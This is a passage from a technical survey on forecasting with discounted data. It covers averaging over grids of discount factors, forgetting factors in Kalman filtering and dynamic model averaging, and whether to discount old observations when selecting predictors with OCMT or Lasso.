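The spacing of the grid implicitly gives some half-lives more weight than others. In the heavy grid, the discount factors are evenly spaced but the half-lives are not. Three of the six members have half-lives under twelve quarters, and only one has a half-life between 18 quarters and infinity. The three members with short half-lives produce similar forecasts. With 100 quarters of data, the noise in the forecasts at γ = 0.903 and γ = 0.922 has a correlation of 0.99, so the second adds almost no new information.

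Adding more values inside the same range therefore changes little. With 100 observations, the newest one gets 2.8% of the weight whether the forecaster uses the six values of the light grid or Pesaran and Pick's 26 values from 0.95 to 1. Where the values lie matters more. When the coefficients drift, halving the gain reduces accuracy about as much as doubling it, which is a reason to space gains by a constant factor. Gains of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08 give half-lives from 69 down to 8 periods, each about twice as long as the next. If the coefficients may well be constant, the forecaster can add a fifth forecast that weights all observations equally.

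Forecasters can refine the average by giving more weight to members that have forecast well. A common rule makes each weight proportional to one divided by the member's MSFE. In the worked example with s = 1, the true MSFEs of 1.174, 1.382 and 1.732 would give weights of about 40%, 34% and 27%, which would lower the combined forecast's MSFE from 1.381 to 1.347. The gain is small because unavoidable error makes up most of every member's MSFE, so even large differences in bias hardly change the weights.

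A rule that reacted more sharply could gain more, since γ = 0.90 alone reaches 1.174. But in practice the forecaster has to estimate the MSFEs from past errors. A sharp rule then becomes similar to choosing a single discount factor by cross-validation, with the same risk of favoring one that did well by chance. Past errors are also little guide to how well a member will forecast after a very recent break.

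The Swiss study compared equal weights with several alternatives, including Akaike weights, which reward fit and penalize extra coefficients, and schemes from machine learning. The choice made little difference, though schemes closer to equal weights did better. Assenmacher-Wesche and Pesaran suggest this is because their models were so similar. The models in a discount grid are at least as similar, since they share the same predictors and data.

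In the global study, Pesaran and colleagues also warn that equal weighting can keep bad models in the average that a forecaster should have left out. In a grid of discount factors, the bad models are most likely to be at the ends, so the range deserves more thought than the weights. Bayesian forecasters treat the weights as probabilities and revise them with each new observation.

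## Forgetting factors in Bayesian models with changing coefficients

Bayesian forecasters describe what they know about a coefficient with a probability distribution. Its mean, b, is the current estimate, and its variance, P, measures the uncertainty of that estimate. The Kalman filter is the standard rule for updating both when a new observation arrives. A forgetting factor, also called a discount factor, replaces the hardest part of the filter with a single number.

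### Predict, compare, update

Suppose a regression has one predictor, error variance V and a coefficient that follows a random walk whose steps have variance W. Each quarter, the forecaster does three things.

1. Predict. The coefficient has probably moved since last quarter, but nobody knows in which direction. The estimate therefore stays at b, while its variance rises from P to P + W. The forecast is xb.
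2. Compare. The outcome y gives a forecast error, e = y − xb. Its expected variance is V + x²(P + W), which combines the regression error with the uncertainty about the coefficient.
3. Update. The estimate moves by x(P + W) / (V + x²(P + W)) times the forecast error, and its variance falls to V(P + W) / (V + x²(P + W)).

Suppose the estimated coefficient on the yield curve's slope is 0.5 with a variance of 0.04, W is 0.01 and V is 9. If the slope is 2 percentage points, the forecast is 1% growth, leaving out the intercept. Adding W raises the coefficient's variance to 0.05. Growth turns out to be 4%, an error of 3 points. The estimate rises by 0.011 times 3, to 0.533, and its variance falls to 0.049. The estimate barely moves because the regression error accounts for 9 of the 9.2 units of forecast variance, so a miss of this size is weak evidence about the coefficient.

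### The forgetting shortcut

The forecaster needs W to run the filter, and with several coefficients W is a matrix of variances and covariances. A VAR with 25 variables and four lags has 2,525 coefficients, so W would have more than three million separate entries. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler (2010), in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*, adopt a solution that engineers proposed in the 1960s. They divide P by γ in the prediction step instead of using W. In the example, γ = 0.95 raises the variance from 0.04 to 0.042, which implies a W of 0.002. A γ of 0.80 would be needed to match the W of 0.01 in that quarter.

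To see the link with discounted least squares, write R for V/P. If V is constant, the three steps then reduce to

R_new = γ R_old + x²

This is the least-squares recursion, and the coefficient estimates are the same too. The two methods agree exactly if the starting variance is so large that the starting estimate has no influence. If the error variance changes over time, the filter gives each squared error a weight of γ^age/V_t, the same combination of discounting and scaling that can limit the effect of pandemic data.

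The shortcut makes a coefficient's assumed drift depend on how uncertain its estimate is. McCulloch made this assumption to justify a common gain, but it has no economic basis. It matters most when a predictor stops varying, as the Treasury bill rate did for 28 quarters after 2008. Over that period, the shortcut at γ = 0.95 multiplies the coefficient's variance by about four. Adding a constant W each quarter, set to the value the shortcut implied in the first quarter, would multiply it by only 2.5.

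Readers should also check how a paper measures memory. Raftery and colleagues give the effective window as 1/(1−γ), the sum of the weights γ^age, which is 20 observations at γ = 0.95. The effective sample size, which describes the precision of a weighted mean, is 39 at the same γ.

### Dynamic model averaging

A forecaster may also doubt which predictors belong in the regression. Bayesian model averaging gives each candidate model a probability and averages the forecasts with these probabilities as weights. Raftery and colleagues let the probabilities change over time, with a second forgetting factor, α, that discounts each model's past performance. They call the method dynamic model averaging. Before a new observation arrives, each model's probability p_k becomes

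q_k = p_k^α / Σ p_j^α

which pulls the probabilities towards equality. After the observation, the new probability is

p_k = q_k f_k(y) / Σ q_j f_j(y)

Here f_k(y) is the probability density of model k's forecast distribution at the outcome y. It is high if the outcome was close to the forecast, relative to the forecast's uncertainty. Raftery and colleagues also add a tiny constant to each p_k^α so that no probability can reach zero.

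The table shows one quarter for two models of inflation, with α = 0.95. Both forecast distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and actual inflation is 3.5%.

| Step | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| After forgetting | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Forecast | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Density at the outcome | 0.130 | 0.352 |
| New probability | 0.579 | 0.421 |

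The combined forecast for that quarter was 2.21%. One clearly better forecast from model B doubles its probability, but model A remains more probable because of its better record.

If both models start with equal probability, repeating these steps gives

log(p_A / p_B) = Σ α^age log(f_A / f_B)

so exponential weights now apply to forecast performance instead of data. This stops one model from taking over permanently. Suppose model A's log density is 0.02 higher in an average quarter. Without forgetting, its probability would approach 1. With α = 0.99, the typical odds settle at about 7 to 1, and with α = 0.95 at only 1.5 to 1.

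Raftery and colleagues developed the method to predict the thickness of metal strip in a rolling mill, and set both γ and α to 0.99. Over the first 175 predictions, while the process was unstable, averaging 17 models gave a mean squared error of 68.9, compared with 77.5 for the best of three models from earlier work. Over the next 18,858 predictions, the errors were 20.6 and 20.7. Averaging therefore helped mainly at the start, when there was little data to identify the best model.

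### Forecasting US inflation

The best-known application in macroeconomics is Koop and Korobilis's *Forecasting Inflation Using Dynamic Model Averaging* (2011), which forecasts quarterly US inflation with 14 candidate predictors, including unemployment, housing starts, the Treasury bill rate and a survey of inflation expectations. Every subset of the predictors is a separate model, giving 16,384 models. Each model also has an intercept, two lags of inflation and an error variance that the forecaster updates with exponential weights. The data begin in 1960, the forecasts run from 1970 to 2008, and each forecast uses the data as published at the time.

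The table gives MSFEs for the GDP deflator, a broad price index, relative to those of an autoregression estimated with equal weights on all past data. "Selection" means forecasting with only the most probable model.

| Method | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, γ = α = 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Averaging, γ = α = 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Selection, γ = α = 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
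| Averaging, γ = 1, α = 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Averaging, γ = α = 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Conventional Bayesian averaging | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| All predictors, γ = 0.99 | 1.69 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| All predictors, equal weights | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| All predictors, 40-quarter rolling window | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Random walk | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.34 |

The gains over the autoregression are large, but discounting old data contributes little to them. With α at 0.99, lowering γ from 1 to 0.99 reduces the MSFE by 0.3% at one quarter, 3% at four and 5% at eight. Discounting past performance contributes more. With constant coefficients, lowering α from 1 to 0.99 reduces the MSFE by 6%, 5% and 11% at the same horizons. For inflation in consumer spending prices, lowering γ to 0.99 raises the one-quarter MSFE by 3%, while lowering α to 0.99 reduces it by 8%.

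Selection with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.95 had the lowest one-quarter MSFE, with a ratio of 0.77. Koop and Korobilis conclude that changes of model matter more than changes in coefficients, at least in these data. But a forecaster in 1970 could not have known which combination would do best. With both factors at 0.99, selection had a one-quarter ratio of 0.95. Conventional Bayesian averaging, which uses constant coefficients and a different prior, did slightly better at one quarter than either version of dynamic averaging in the table.

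With all predictors and γ = 0.99, the one-quarter MSFE is 61% higher than that of the equal-weights regression on the same predictors. Discounting is unlikely to explain the difference, because the weights at this γ are close to equal in samples of this length. The starting values or the changing error variance, which also affects the weights, may explain it instead.

Dynamic averaging also beat the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts, which are available up to 2003, at one quarter ahead. Its mean absolute error was 12% lower than the staff's with both factors at 0.99 and 15% lower with both at 0.95. At four quarters ahead, its error was about 12% higher than the staff's with both factors at 0.99 and about equal with both at 0.95.

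### Large vector autoregressions

The shortcut is most useful in models too large for simulation methods. In *Large Time-Varying Parameter VARs*, Koop and Korobilis (2013) forecast US GDP growth, the change in inflation and the change in the federal funds rate with VARs of 3, 7 and 25 variables. The forecasts run from 1975 to 2010. They set γ and α to 0.99 and update the error variances with a separate decay factor of 0.96. Each quarter, they forecast with the most probable of 21 models, one for each pairing of the three sizes with seven degrees of shrinkage.

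One quarter ahead, this selection had a lower MSFE than almost every VAR of fixed size. A three-variable VAR estimated by ordinary least squares had an MSFE 19% higher than the selection's for GDP growth, 9% higher for inflation and 76% higher for the interest rate. These gains reflect the combined effects of shrinkage, changing volatility, changing size and changing coefficients. The next table isolates the effect of changing coefficients by dividing the MSFE of each VAR with γ = 0.99 by that of the same-sized VAR with constant coefficients. Both versions allow volatility to change.

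| VAR | Coefficients | GDP growth | Inflation | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables | 39 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| 7 variables | 203 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 25 variables | 2,525 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Discounting makes little difference in the smaller models. It appears to help in the largest, but for GDP growth the 25-variable VAR with constant coefficients and constant volatility did just as well. Letting volatility change matters much more for the whole forecast distribution. In the three-variable VAR with constant coefficients, doing so raised the sum of log densities by 41 at the one-quarter horizon. At many longer horizons, VARs with constant coefficients and changing volatility had the best forecast distributions.

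Koop and Korobilis also tried a discount factor that responds to forecast errors:

γ_t = 0.96 + 0.04 × 1.1^(−q)

Here q is the sum of squared forecast errors from the previous quarter, rounded to a whole number, with each variable in units of its standard deviation. γ_t is 1 after a perfect forecast and 0.975 at q = 10. In the three-variable VAR, γ_t fell towards 0.96 around oil shocks, stock market crashes and recessions. The forecasts were about as accurate as with γ fixed at 0.99. The formula lowers γ_t after every large error, whether or not the coefficients have changed, so after the second quarter of 2020 it would have discounted older data fastest just when the newest observation was least reliable.

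### A discount grid as competing models

Dynamic model averaging can also choose between discount factors. The forecaster estimates the same regression with several values of γ, treats each version as a model and updates the models' probabilities. *Forecasting Equity Premia using Bayesian Dynamic Model Averaging* (Beckmann and Schüssler, 2014) does this for US stock returns. Its models differ in their predictors, in γ and in how fast volatility changes. The paper also uses a grid of values for α and weights each value according to the data. At α = 0, all models have equal weights, so the simple mean over a discount grid is a special case.

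Changing weights can make a combined forecast more accurate than a simple mean, as the example with γ = 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 shows. Suppose the three versions have equal probabilities when average growth changes by one standard deviation of the error, α is 0.99, and every forecast distribution has a variance of 1. Ten quarters later, the expected differences in log density give weights of about 62%, 28% and 11%. The combined forecast then has an MSFE of 1.26, compared with 1.38 for the simple mean and 1.17 for γ = 0.90 alone.

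Actual weights would help less than this. After the ten quarters, the log odds between the outer two versions have a mean of 1.7 and a standard deviation of about 1, so in some samples the weights would hardly move. The versions are also unlikely to start with equal probabilities. After 90 quarters without a break, γ = 0.99 would typically be more than twice as probable as γ = 0.90 because its forecasts are less noisy, and that lead takes time to reverse. The simple mean misses most of the gain after a break but avoids both problems.

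Trying a grid of forgetting factors adds trivial computation for a single regression. Koop and Korobilis did not use a grid for inflation because ten values for each of the two forgetting factors would have meant running their 16,384 models a hundred times. In the stock-return study, the data favored stable or slowly drifting coefficients. The investment gains from the more flexible models came largely from 1973–75 and 2008–09, so they are weak evidence that these models would help in ordinary years.

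### Discounting performance in layers

Dynamic averaging still requires a choice of α. Bernaciak and Griffin (2022), in *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection in time series models*, reduce its importance by repeating the averaging. They first combine the models once for each α on a grid, with weights proportional to

exp(Σ α^age × score)

Bernaciak and Griffin treat combined forecasts as models, score them, discount those scores with another factor and average again, which adds a layer. The score can be the log density or any other measure of forecast quality, such as an investor's return relative to risk. The forecaster still chooses the factor in the last layer, but it affects the result less. Bernaciak and Griffin prove that the forecasts converge as the number of layers grows, so this choice eventually stops affecting the result.

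They tested this on artificial data in which the true average jumps between three levels and each of 20 forecasters assumes an average that never changes. After tuning on the first 250 of 2,001 observations, ordinary dynamic averaging had a mean log score of −0.50 and the two-layer version −0.42. The difference of 0.08 means the two-layer version gave the outcomes about 8% more probability density, as a geometric average. Standard Bayesian averaging scored −4.34 because it soon settled on a single forecaster.

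They also forecast nine exchange rates against the dollar each month, using data from 1989 to 2020. With 32 models, the two-layer method scored 22.15. The best rival, a simple mean of the four models with the best recent scores, scored 22.10, even though it had the advantage of settings chosen with hindsight. The average α in the first layer was about 0.77, far below the values Koop and Korobilis used for inflation. At that rate, a model's score loses half its weight in under three months. The average fell further when exchange rates became volatile.

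The method did poorly on US inflation, where it combined only four models. In some periods, all four missed in the same direction, and a weighted mean cannot lie outside the range of the forecasts it averages. Bayesian predictive synthesis, which is slower but can correct shared biases, did best. The models in a discount grid can also all miss in the same direction when coefficients drift or have just jumped.

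Averaging distributions also tends to overstate uncertainty. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, explain that the variance of a weighted mixture equals the members' average variance plus the variance of their forecasts around the combined one. That second term is the amount by which averaging lowers the squared error. In the example with a break of one standard deviation, suppose each of the three versions has a forecast variance equal to its own MSFE. With equal weights, the mixture has a variance of 1.477, while the MSFE of the average forecast is 1.381, so the mixture's variance is 7% too high.

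Wu and Griffin correct such errors by reshaping the combined distribution according to where past outcomes fell within it, and the correction changes over time. They apply it to forecasts of nine exchange rates and US inflation, using distributions combined by loss discounting and by Bayesian predictive synthesis. The reported probabilities generally became more reliable, but accuracy improved mainly where the original distributions were badly wrong.

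### Estimating the drift instead

Other researchers keep the drifting coefficients but estimate the drift. Goulet Coulombe (2025), in *Time-varying parameters as ridge regressions*, treats the problem as a penalized regression. With one predictor, the forecaster chooses a whole path of coefficients that minimizes

Σ (y_t − β_t x_t)² + c Σ (β_t − β_{t−1})²

Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on squared coefficients, which here are the steps. A large c keeps the path nearly flat, and a small c lets it follow the data. If the errors and steps are normal and c equals V/W, the last coefficient on the path is the estimate from a Kalman filter that starts with no information about the coefficient.

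With only an intercept, the penalty c equals 1/δ², where δ is the drift-to-noise ratio. In a long sample, a penalty of 100 gives the same forecast as exponential weights with γ = 0.905, and a penalty of 380 corresponds to γ = 0.95. Choosing c by cross-validation is then the same problem as choosing γ, with the same risk of fitting noise. The two methods differ when there are several predictors, because the penalty does not tie a coefficient's drift to its uncertainty, and the forecaster can penalize some coefficients more than others.

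Another approach is to let coefficients change together. Amir-Ahmadi, Mlikota and Stevanović (2025) argue in *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* that coefficients in a VAR can change even when the economy's structure does not. A linear model approximates a nonlinear economy, and the best approximation depends on the economy's current state. Since a few underlying shocks drive that state, they should drive all the coefficients too.

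In their model, the intercepts, the other coefficients and the volatilities therefore follow a small number of common factors. In US data, these factors move closely with measures of economic uncertainty and of finance's contribution to economic activity. The model forecast better than both a VAR with constant coefficients and one whose coefficients drift independently. Their explanation also supports weighting old data by how similar economic conditions were to current ones, as Artemova and colleagues do with recessions, rather than by age alone.

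### How uncertain the gain is

Most of these comparisons report a ratio of errors without measuring how much it could vary by chance. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, calculate confidence bands for such ratios. Their example compares forecasts of US GDP growth, inflation and the federal funds rate from a standard VAR with changing coefficients and volatility against those from a version with constant parameters. The changing parameters are estimated by simulation, without forgetting factors.

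Across all variables and horizons, letting parameters change over time improved point forecasts by an estimated 1.8% and forecasts of the whole distribution by 6.2%. The estimates are considerably less certain for point forecasts, longer horizons and the federal funds rate, so the small gain in point forecasts calls for caution.

The evidence is stronger at short horizons. When Pohle and colleagues scored the joint distribution of the three variables, the improvement was about 15% one quarter ahead, then declined but stayed statistically significant up to the third quarter. Their 90% bands cover all horizons at once, to allow for the chance that one of many comparisons looks good by luck. This makes them considerably wider than bands for one horizon at a time. Those single-horizon bands themselves become about twice as wide when they allow for dependence between forecast errors in neighbouring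 quarters.

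## Down-weighting when the predictors must also be selected

A forecaster of GDP growth may have dozens of candidate predictors, such as interest rates, share prices and growth abroad. Including them all in one regression makes the estimates very noisy when past data are discounted, even if every predictor is useful. Dynamic model averaging instead runs a model on every subset of the predictors, but 100 candidates have about 10³⁰ subsets, which is too many to run. The forecaster therefore has to select a few predictors first, and the selection relies on the same past observations as the estimation.

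Chudik and colleagues (*Journal of Econometrics*, 2024) recommend weighting all observations equally when selecting predictors and discounting old data only when estimating the coefficients.

### Two ways to select predictors

Their selection method is one covariate at a time multiple testing (OCMT), which Chudik and Pesaran developed with George Kapetanios in 2018.

1. Regress the target on each candidate separately, along with an intercept and any variables that the forecaster always includes.
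2. Divide each candidate's estimated coefficient by its standard error to get a t-ratio.
3. Keep the candidates whose t-ratios exceed a threshold in absolute value.
4. Regress the target on all the remaining candidates together, and forecast from that regression.

The threshold is

c = Φ⁻¹(1 − p / (2N^δ))

where N is the number of candidates, p is the significance level for a single test, δ sets how fast the threshold rises with N, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With p = 0.05 and δ = 1, the threshold is 1.96 for one candidate, 3.02 for 20 and 3.48 for 100. If all 100 candidates were useless, about five would pass a threshold of 1.96, but on average only 0.05 would pass one of 3.48.

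A candidate can also pass because it is correlated with a useful predictor. Chudik and colleagues call useful predictors "signals" and these correlated candidates "pseudo-signals". OCMT keeps pseudo-signals, and the final regression should give them coefficients close to zero.

The best-known alternative is Lasso, which picks the coefficients that minimize

Σ (y_t − Σ b_i x_it)² + φ Σ |b_i|

Lasso selects predictors and estimates their coefficients in one step, so down-weighting past observations affects both. Its penalty φ, which forecasters usually choose by cross-validation, shrinks all coefficients and sets weak ones to exactly zero. One covariate at a time multiple testing (OCMT) separates selection from estimation, so the forecaster can use different weights for each.

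Lasso and OCMT also rely on different conditions. Even with constant coefficients, Lasso selects reliably only if the correlations among candidates are not too strong. This condition fails, for example, when two uncorrelated signals both raise the target and a third candidate has no effect of its own but a correlation of 0.6 with each signal. OCMT allows correlations of any strength, but the number of pseudo-signals (candidates that have no effect of their own but are correlated with signals) must grow more slowly than the square root of the sample length.

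Macroeconomic series can easily break the second condition, because many of them move together over the business cycle. One solution is to estimate these common movements first, include them in every regression, and test only the part of each candidate predictor that they don't explain. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (Pesaran and Smith, 2024) similarly combines selected predictors with estimated common factors to forecast UK inflation.

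### Why selection benefits from old data

Forecasters need to know the current size of a predictor's coefficient to make a forecast, but to select the predictor they only need to know that the coefficient is not zero. Suppose a coefficient was 0.6 in the first half of the sample and 0.2 in the second. The average of 0.4 is a poor estimate for forecasting, but it correctly shows that the predictor is useful.

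The expected t-ratio grows with the square root of the sample size, so discounting makes useful predictors harder to find. Suppose there are 100 candidates and 100 quarters of data, and a one-standard-deviation increase in one predictor raises the target by 0.4 error standard deviations on average. With equal weights, that predictor's expected t-ratio is 4, and it passes the threshold of 3.48 about 70% of the time. At γ = 0.95, the effective sample size is 39 quarters. Even with a correctly calculated standard error, the expected t-ratio falls to 2.5 and the chance of selection to about 16%.

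Chudik and colleagues prove that, in long samples, OCMT with equal weights selects all the signals and none of the candidates unrelated to the target, with a probability approaching 1. The number of candidates can exceed the number of observations. The main conditions are:

- There is a fixed number of signals.
- Each signal's average coefficient is not zero, or shrinks towards zero more slowly than 1/√T as the sample grows.
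- Correlations among predictors do not cancel out a signal's effect in its single regression.
- The coefficients change independently of the candidates.
- Extreme values of the data and coefficients are rare.
- A coefficient's deviations from its mean are unpredictable from past data, although the mean itself can change over time.

The last condition allows breaks at fixed dates and random fluctuations around a changing mean. But it rules out the standard random walk, in which this quarter's deviation from the mean is the best prediction of the next one. Chudik and colleagues say the result can be extended to weak dependence over time, but a random walk's dependence is not weak. The theorem therefore does not cover the kind of drift for which exponential weights are best.

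Two further theorems concern the regression on the selected predictors, with all observations weighted equally. If the number of pseudo-signals grows slowly enough, and either the mean coefficients or the predictors' covariances are constant, the estimated coefficients approach the true coefficients' averages for the signals and zero for the pseudo-signals. The average squared residual approaches the error variance plus a term that arises from treating changing coefficients as constant. In long samples, selection adds less error than ordinary sampling does.

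The theorems do not show that discounting improves forecasts made after selection. In the January 2023 version, Chudik and colleagues say they add nothing to existing research on the forecasting stage.

### Predictors that matter only recently

The argument for equal weights fails when a predictor has only recently become useful. Suppose its effect was zero for 80 quarters and has been 0.8 for the last 20. With equal weights, the average effect is only 0.16, the expected t-ratio is 1.6, and the chance of passing the threshold of 3.48 is about 3%. At γ = 0.95, the last 20 quarters have 65% of the weight, so the average effect is 0.52 and the chance of selection is about 39%, despite the smaller effective sample size.

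The theorem excludes such predictors because, if the useful period stays at 20 quarters while the sample grows, their average coefficient shrinks in proportion to 1/T, which is too fast. Chudik and colleagues call them weak signals and say they are often indistinguishable from noise. That is true of their average effect over the sample, but the forecast depends on their current effect. Selection with equal weights can also miss a predictor whose effect has changed sign. If its coefficient was 1 in the first half of the sample and −1 in the second, it will usually be missed because its average coefficient is zero.

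The opposite case is less serious. Selection with equal weights may include a predictor that used to matter but no longer does. Discounting at the estimation stage then pulls its coefficient towards zero, so the forecast suffers mainly from the noise of estimating one extra coefficient.

### Simulations with 20 to 100 candidates

In the December 2023 version, Chudik and colleagues compare the options on simulated data in which four of the 20, 40 or 100 candidate predictors are signals. In the unstable designs, two signals have coefficients of 2 in the first third of the sample, 0 in the second and 1 in the last. The other two have coefficients of 0.5 in the first half and 1.5 in the second. All four coefficients also fluctuate randomly, and the correlation between neighbouring candidates falls from 0.8 to 0.4 halfway through the sample.

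The table gives MSFEs for OCMT with unstable coefficients. Each figure is an average over four experiments, which include or omit a lag of the target and have a regression fit of 30% or 50%. Each experiment has 2,000 samples. Light and heavy discounting mean averaging forecasts over the light and heavy grids of discount factors. Comparisons are best made within a row, because the artificial data differ between rows.

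| Candidates | Periods | No discounting | Light, estimation only | Heavy, estimation only | Light, both stages | Heavy, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 33.68 | 32.77 | 33.24 | 33.38 | 34.79 |
| 20 | 200 | 27.18 | 25.75 | 26.51 | 26.48 | 29.45 |
| 20 | 500 | 26.26 | 24.58 | 26.04 | 26.00 | 31.46 |
| 40 | 100 | 30.55 | 29.54 | 29.77 | 30.08 | 32.15 |
| 40 | 200 | 32.65 | 31.93 | 33.22 | 33.29 | 40.09 |
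| 40 | 500 | 25.68 | 24.23 | 25.47 | 28.63 | 42.35 |
| 100 | 100 | 31.60 | 30.75 | 30.90 | 31.46 | 35.07 |
| 100 | 200 | 30.68 | 28.96 | 30.00 | 31.10 | 40.90 |
| 100 | 500 | 26.63 | 25.00 | 26.84 | 34.56 | 64.47 |

When the coefficients are unstable, light discounting at the estimation stage alone lowers the MSFE in all nine designs, by 2% to 6% relative to no discounting. Heavy discounting lowers it in seven, by at most 3%. When the coefficients are constant, light discounting raises the MSFE by 1% to 7% and heavy discounting by 3% to 16%. Averaged over the nine designs, light discounting lowers the MSFE by 4.4% with unstable coefficients and raises it by 3.2% with constant ones. A forecaster who thinks this kind of instability is at least about as likely as constant coefficients therefore has reason to discount lightly.

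Discounting at both the selection and estimation stages is worse in every row than discounting only at the estimation stage. Light discounting at both stages still beats no discounting in five of the nine designs. With heavy discounting and 100 candidate predictors, the loss grows from 11% at 100 periods to 142% at 500.

With stable coefficients, 100 candidate predictors and 500 periods, heavy discounting at both stages raised the MSFE from 22.91 to 62.79. Missing every signal would have raised it to roughly 40 at most, so the tests must have selected many useless predictors.

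The usual t-ratio has this effect if the forecaster applies it unchanged to down-weighted data, as the paper's description implies. Down-weighting shrinks old residuals towards zero, but the formula still divides the sum of squared residuals by the full number of periods. This makes the standard error too small. For a useless predictor with independent observations, the standard deviation of the t-ratio is then

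√(T / effective sample size)

instead of 1. The next table shows the consequences at γ = 0.95 when all 100 candidates are useless and the threshold is 3.48.

| Periods | Standard deviation of the t-ratio | Useless predictors selected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 200 | 2.3 | 12 |
| 500 | 3.6 | 33 |

A corrected standard error would remove most of these false selections, though the tests would still be weaker than with equal weights. The simulations therefore probably overstate the harm discounting does during selection. They also omit the case in which discounting should help most, where a signal has become useful only recently. All four signals in the simulations have an average coefficient of 1.

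Even without discounting, Lasso's MSFEs were 1% to 4% higher than OCMT's in the unstable designs. With 100 candidates and 100 periods, Lasso found 72% of the signals, compared with 61% for OCMT, but it selected 14.5 predictors on average rather than three. Light discounting lowered Lasso's MSFE in seven of the nine unstable designs, usually by less than 1%, but heavy discounting raised it in all nine.

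Chudik and colleagues also tried selecting predictors with Lasso on equally weighted data and then estimating the coefficients by discounted least squares. Overall, this did worse than applying Lasso directly to discounted data. The advice to separate the two stages therefore does not apply to Lasso, perhaps because the second regression removes the shrinkage that limits the noise from the many unnecessary predictors Lasso selects.

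### Output growth in 33 countries

The main macroeconomic test forecasts output growth over the next one and two years in 20 advanced and 13 emerging economies. The data run from 1979 to 2016, and the forecasts begin in 1997. Every regression includes an intercept and the latest quarter's growth. Up to 15 other variables are candidate predictors, including domestic and foreign interest rates and foreign growth. The table gives the MSFEs of OCMT relative to its MSFEs without discounting at either stage.

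| Discounting | 1 year, all | 1 year, advanced | 1 year, emerging | 2 years, all | 2 years, advanced | 2 years, emerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, estimation only | 0.964 | 0.950 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 0.935 | 0.974 |
| Light, both stages | 0.971 | 0.933 | 0.995 | 0.963 | 0.931 | 0.988 |
| Heavy, estimation only | 0.984 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.955 | 1.002 |
| Heavy, both stages | 1.006 | 0.949 | 1.043 | 1.047 | 0.989 | 1.094 |

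Light discounting only at the estimation stage beat no discounting by about 4% at both horizons. This gain is statistically significant by the paper's test, although the test again assumes that errors are independent across countries. The smaller gains from heavy discounting are not significant.

Chudik and colleagues conclude that discounting at the selection stage made forecasts worse. That is true for all 33 countries together, although the difference is significant only for heavy discounting in forecasts two years ahead. But in the advanced economies, discounting at both stages gave better forecasts than discounting only at the estimation stage in three of four comparisons.

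One possible reason is that some predictors had only recently become useful in these countries. Another is that OCMT's threshold was too strict, and discounting happened to let more predictors through. Lasso, which selected more predictors, also did better than OCMT in the advanced economies at the one-year horizon. With light discounting, its MSFE there was 7% lower than that of OCMT with light discounting at the estimation stage alone, but at two years it was 3% higher.

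With equal weights at the selection stage, OCMT chose an average of 0.1 candidates per forecast and never more than two. Most of its forecasts therefore came from a regression on the latest quarter's growth alone, so light discounting mainly improved that simple autoregression. No selection method significantly beat the autoregression with light discounting, so the application is better evidence for discounting when estimating coefficients than for any method of choosing predictors.

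Chudik and colleagues also forecast euro-area output growth using the forecasts of 25 professionals surveyed by the European Central Bank. They report that discounting at the selection stage again made forecasts worse. In the abstract of their August 2024 revision, they still recommend using equal weights for selection and discounting only when forecasting.

For monthly returns on 28 Dow Jones stocks, discounting only at the estimation stage raised the MSFE by 0.7% with the light grid and 1.5% with the heavy grid. Discounting at both stages raised it by 11% and 41%, respectively.
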